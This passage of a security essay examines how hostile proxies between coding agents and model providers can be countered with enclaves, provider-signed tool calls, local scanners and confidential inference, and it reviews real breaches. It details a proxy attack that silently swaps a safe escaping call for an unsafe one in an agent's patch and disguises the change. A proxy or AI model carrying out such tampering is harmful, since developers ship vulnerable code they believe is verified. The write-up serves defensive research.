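Requiring two independent signatures for one machine is more useful. A client could demand both AMD's attestation and the cloud company's own proof that it owns the machine. Then neither AMD nor someone who had stolen an AMD key could impersonate the proxy alone, though the cloud company could still attack the machine's memory directly. A client that wants to use Amazon's cloud without relying on Amazon's signature can choose a server with SEV-SNP, where AMD signs the attestation, but it must then accept the attacks that a hostile hypervisor can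 make on AMD's design.

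## What happens to the prompt after it leaves the proxy

An enclave proxy hides the prompt from the proxy's host but not from the model provider. AEGIS sends the provider the agent's request unchanged, and the provider decrypts it on its own servers. This makes AEGIS easy to deploy, because the provider doesn't have to attest, sign or install anything, but it also means Xie and colleagues have to assume that the provider and the model are honest.

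### Plaintext at the provider

Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep prompts. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers get a policy but no evidence that the provider's software follows it.

In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore reported a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), the results revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter disconnected three providers. Kang describes what appears to be the same investigation but credits the security firm Dragos. The findings included requests marked for zero retention, and OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints from that category.

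The three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, so the case is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. But an enclave proxy in front of any of the three would have made no difference, since it would have forwarded the planted secrets along with everything else.

The table compares the main alternatives, assuming that every part works as designed and the client's machine is clean.

| Arrangement | Can the proxy's host read the prompt? | Can the host change a tool call unnoticed? | Can the provider read the prompt? | Can the company inspect traffic centrally? |
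|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the host can bypass it |
| Proxy in an enclave | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct connection | No proxy | No proxy | Yes | No |
| Ordinary proxy, provider signs tool calls | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the proxy never rewrites tool calls |
| Ordinary proxy, scanner on the client | Yes, except what the scanner removes | Yes | Yes, except what the scanner removes | No |
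| Direct connection to a model in an enclave | No proxy | No proxy | No | No |
| Proxy and model both in enclaves | No | No | No | Yes |

Connecting directly to the provider is the simplest defense against a hostile proxy. It suits a developer who was using an unknown reseller to save money. But a company that connects directly loses its central inspection and needs a provider key on every developer's machine, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

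### Signing what the agent will run

A provider's signature lets the client detect tampering while still using the proxy. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a design for this called sign-c.

Tampering is hard to notice. In one test, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's patch contained `conditional_escape(value)`, which makes untrusted text safe to display. The proxy changed this to `mark_safe(value)`, which skips that protection and reopens a known security hole. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The proxy can also ask the same model to rewrite the surrounding explanation so that its style doesn't reveal the change.

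In 60 runs on Django bugs, the code failed a hidden security test 69% of the time with tampering and 10.5% without it. The tampered code passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs. The paper's introduction says that all the tampered code that failed the security test passed the public tests, which is impossible on these figures. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness.

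Signing the whole response would break too easily, because honest proxies reorder fields and change spacing. sign-c instead reduces the response to the parts that an agent acts on: the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the model's reason for stopping. A gateway at the provider then signs

$$b = \langle s,\ t,\ H(\kappa(q)),\ H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

where $s$ is the session, $t$ is the turn, $q$ is the request, $c$ is the executable part of the response, $\kappa$ is the reduction to a standard form and $H$ is a hash function. A small program on the developer's machine, the shim, recomputes $b$ from what it received and passes on the tool call only if the signature matches. The session and turn numbers stop the proxy from replaying an old tool call.

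The shim must already have a list of which providers sign and what their public keys are. Otherwise the proxy could remove a signature without the shim detecting it.

sign-c rejected all 411 tampered responses in the coding tests. It added a median of 2.97 ms to model calls that took 17.8 seconds. It also accepted all 694 honest responses in a separate test, which is compatible with a false-rejection rate of up to 0.4% at 95% confidence. That result covers reordered fields and changed spacing, but not the reassembly of streamed replies, which matters for coding agents. Luo and colleagues ran the signing gateway themselves, so the design still needs a provider to adopt it.

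The signature doesn't cover ordinary prose, so a proxy could still change the explanation a developer reads before approving a command. The signature also doesn't hide the prompt. An optional layer encrypts the message between the shim and the provider's gateway, leaving only routing details, such as the model's name, readable. With this layer, the proxy can still choose a provider and attach a key, but it can't inspect the rest of the message.

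An inspection proxy can work with signed responses as long as it either blocks them or passes them on unchanged. Portcullis, the masking proxy, puts real names and addresses back into replies. If it did this inside a signed tool call, the shim would reject the altered call.

Provider signatures are still worth adding to an enclave proxy because they don't depend on the proxy's hardware. An attacker who broke the enclave could read prompts but not forge a tool call. Signatures don't help against a harmful command that the model itself produces, because the provider will sign it like any other.

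A signature also doesn't identify the model that wrote the response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that could do this. A provider would commit to a model and prove that each response came from it, which would expose a cheaper model substituted along the way. The provider would still see the prompt, because it needs the text to run the model.

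### Inspecting on the client's own machine

A scanner on the developer's machine can keep passwords from reaching any server, including the provider's, but local scanners are much worse at detecting altered tool calls. Luo and colleagues tested several detectors on their tampered code, allowing each a 5% false-alarm rate. The best one, which flags improbable text, caught 30% of the changes to the programming exercises and 9% of those to Django. The detectors missed most of the changes because the altered code was valid and plausible.

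They also tested CaMeL, a defence that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data, on a set of general office and travel tasks. CaMeL cut the attack's success rate from 74.6% to about 14.5%, but the agent completed only 37.9% of its tasks, compared with 87.2% without an attack or a defence. One change to the attack then raised the success rate to 50.1%.

Local inspection also depends on the machine being clean. In September, the security team of Rust's package registry warned that attackers were inviting prominent developers to video calls, perhaps about a job, and persuading them to install a supposedly missing audio codec or run a command (reported in Willison, 2026). The trick had led to a successful attack on a Rust package the month before. Malware installed this way could read prompts under every arrangement in the table and could also switch off a local scanner.

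The developer can avoid servers by running the model locally. Of all AI features, those that run locally worry the Electronic Frontier Foundation least. The journal app solstone runs its model locally on most computers, according to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026). But solstone's model is small, and a coding agent usually needs a much larger one.

### Running the model in an enclave

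The provider can also run the model in an enclave so that its staff can't read the prompts. The client checks an attestation and sends the encrypted prompt to a confidential virtual machine. This machine decrypts the prompt, converts it into tokens and passes them to a graphics processor with its own enclave support.

Data crossing between the main processor and the graphics processor has to be encrypted, which delays every operation the main processor starts on the graphics processor. A large model spends longer computing in each operation, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time. Hazy Research measured the slowdown on NVIDIA's H100 in 2025. With 4 to 16 requests processed together, a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5% slower, and one with 8 billion ran 4.6% slower. Averaged over all batch sizes, a 32-billion-parameter model handled 0.3% fewer requests per second.

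The slowdown grew significantly for batches of 32 or more. Hazy Research consider such batches unusual for chat, but a busy provider has good reason to run them to get more out of expensive hardware. Attestation added another 2–6 seconds at the start of each chat.

The slowdown also depends on the software. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports that straightforward use of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, was 1.87 times slower inside the enclave. After optimisation, the added latency was about 1% for models with more than 30 billion parameters.

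For most companies, the choice of models is a bigger obstacle than speed:

- Phala and NEAR AI serve models in enclaves, and Venice resells access to such models. NEAR AI's include GLM-5.3-Flash, which is an open model.
- Cohere added the option to Model Vault, its service for businesses, in September 2026, as Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports.
- Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too large for a phone. NVIDIA describes its models as custom-built by Apple and Google.
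- OpenAI began testing the method with a small group of business customers in November 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*.
- Anthropic has published a white paper on it.

A company that wants a leading model from OpenAI or Anthropic therefore mostly can't get it this way yet, and its enclave proxy will send prompts to an ordinary provider.

### The Private Cloud Compute flaw

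PCC clients check a server's attestation and a public log before sending anything, and Apple publishes the server software for outsiders to test. Drinor, a researcher at the security firm Sentry, still found a way to make a server leak information, and Apple paid a $150,000 reward. The public record appeared in May 2026, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explained the flaw at the end of July.

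When a PCC server starts, a program with full administrator rights downloads and unpacks the rest of the software. For some archive formats, the program did not check the file names inside the archive, so a malicious archive could place files outside the intended folder. The validation function at this point in the published source code was empty, and checking the archive's hash was optional.

Drinor used the flaw to add a settings file for a logging service, which then sent the server's records to Drinor's machine. PCC is meant to let only approved fields leave a server. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists app identifiers, token counts and response times among the leaked data, but not prompts. A proxy's host can learn much of this anyway by watching encrypted traffic.

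The attestation didn't reveal the change because it covered the approved software but not the files on the writable disk that could change how that software behaved. WhatsApp's system had a similar fault, because it read some settings after the platform had taken the measurement.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. An attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network. Drinor tested the attack only in the virtual environment that Apple provides for researchers. Apple has since fixed the flaw, which would have been much harder to find if Apple had kept its server software secret.

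Smaller services had worse failures in November 2026, which Miller describes:

- Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave.
- NEAR AI's enclaves ran SGLang, a program that serves models. One of its administrative functions could turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI had set no password for it. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an attacker reach an administrative function from outside and run malicious code.
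- Venice passes encrypted prompts to enclaves run by others. The key for encrypting the reply travelled outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrote it on every request. An insider there could have substituted their own key and read the replies.

Volunteers had reviewed the software in two of these cases. One team noticed in August that NEAR AI's administrative functions had no password, but it missed both bugs that the attacker later used. Four reviews of Venice's code, including Miller's own, missed the problem with the reply key.

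### Checking a chain of enclaves

A company that wants to inspect prompts and also hide them from the provider needs an attested proxy in front of an attested model. The client's connection ends at the proxy, so the client can't check the model server directly.

The proxy therefore has to check the model server on the client's behalf. The client reads the proxy's source code to confirm that it does this, and uses the proxy's attestation to confirm that this code is running. AEGIS would need to add this check, because it currently accepts any provider with a valid web certificate for the right name. The proxy would also need a list of approved measurements for the model server, either in its own image or signed by someone the client trusts.

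The solstone app, whose cloud service runs in Microsoft's Azure, is a good model for that step. According to jer and extro, the app verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report before it sends a credential or any content. It also verifies a fresh signed statement of what the machine booted and separate evidence from the graphics processor. It takes the firmware level from the chip's certificate and refuses anything below a minimum. The expected values are part of the app's open-source release, so the company can't secretly change them for one user. If a check fails, the app sends nothing and doesn't fall back to another service.

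For the whole chain, the client has to establish the following:

| Point on the path | What has to be true | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Client's machine | It has no malware, and the checking program comes from reviewed source | The client, without help from attestation |
| Client to proxy | The attestation is fresh, matches the approved code and firmware, and belongs to this connection and to a machine with a trusted owner | The client's software, before each session |
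| Inside the proxy | The code inspects prompts as promised and sends them only to model servers that it has checked | Somebody who reads the source, once per release |
| Proxy to model server | The same conditions hold as for the proxy, and the graphics processor is genuine, protected and part of that server | The proxy's measured code |
| Inside the model server | It keeps no prompts, has no open administrative functions, and loads no unmeasured settings that change its behaviour | Somebody who reads the source and the configuration |
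| Reply to the client | Nobody between the enclaves and the client can replace the keys that protect the reply | The proxy's code and the client's software |

The graphics processor's attestation evidence needs particular care, because TEE.fail shows that an attacker with a stolen CPU key can pass off a graphics processor in another computer as their own.

The inside of the model server is the hardest part to check. As *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes, attestation doesn't show whether a program follows a policy, such as not using prompts for training. Somebody has to read the code, and a model server has far more of it than AEGIS's relay. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted service. It took place in 2025 and covered dstack, the enclave toolkit they all depend on. Cohere plans to publish all the software that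 serves models in Model Vault so outside auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data.
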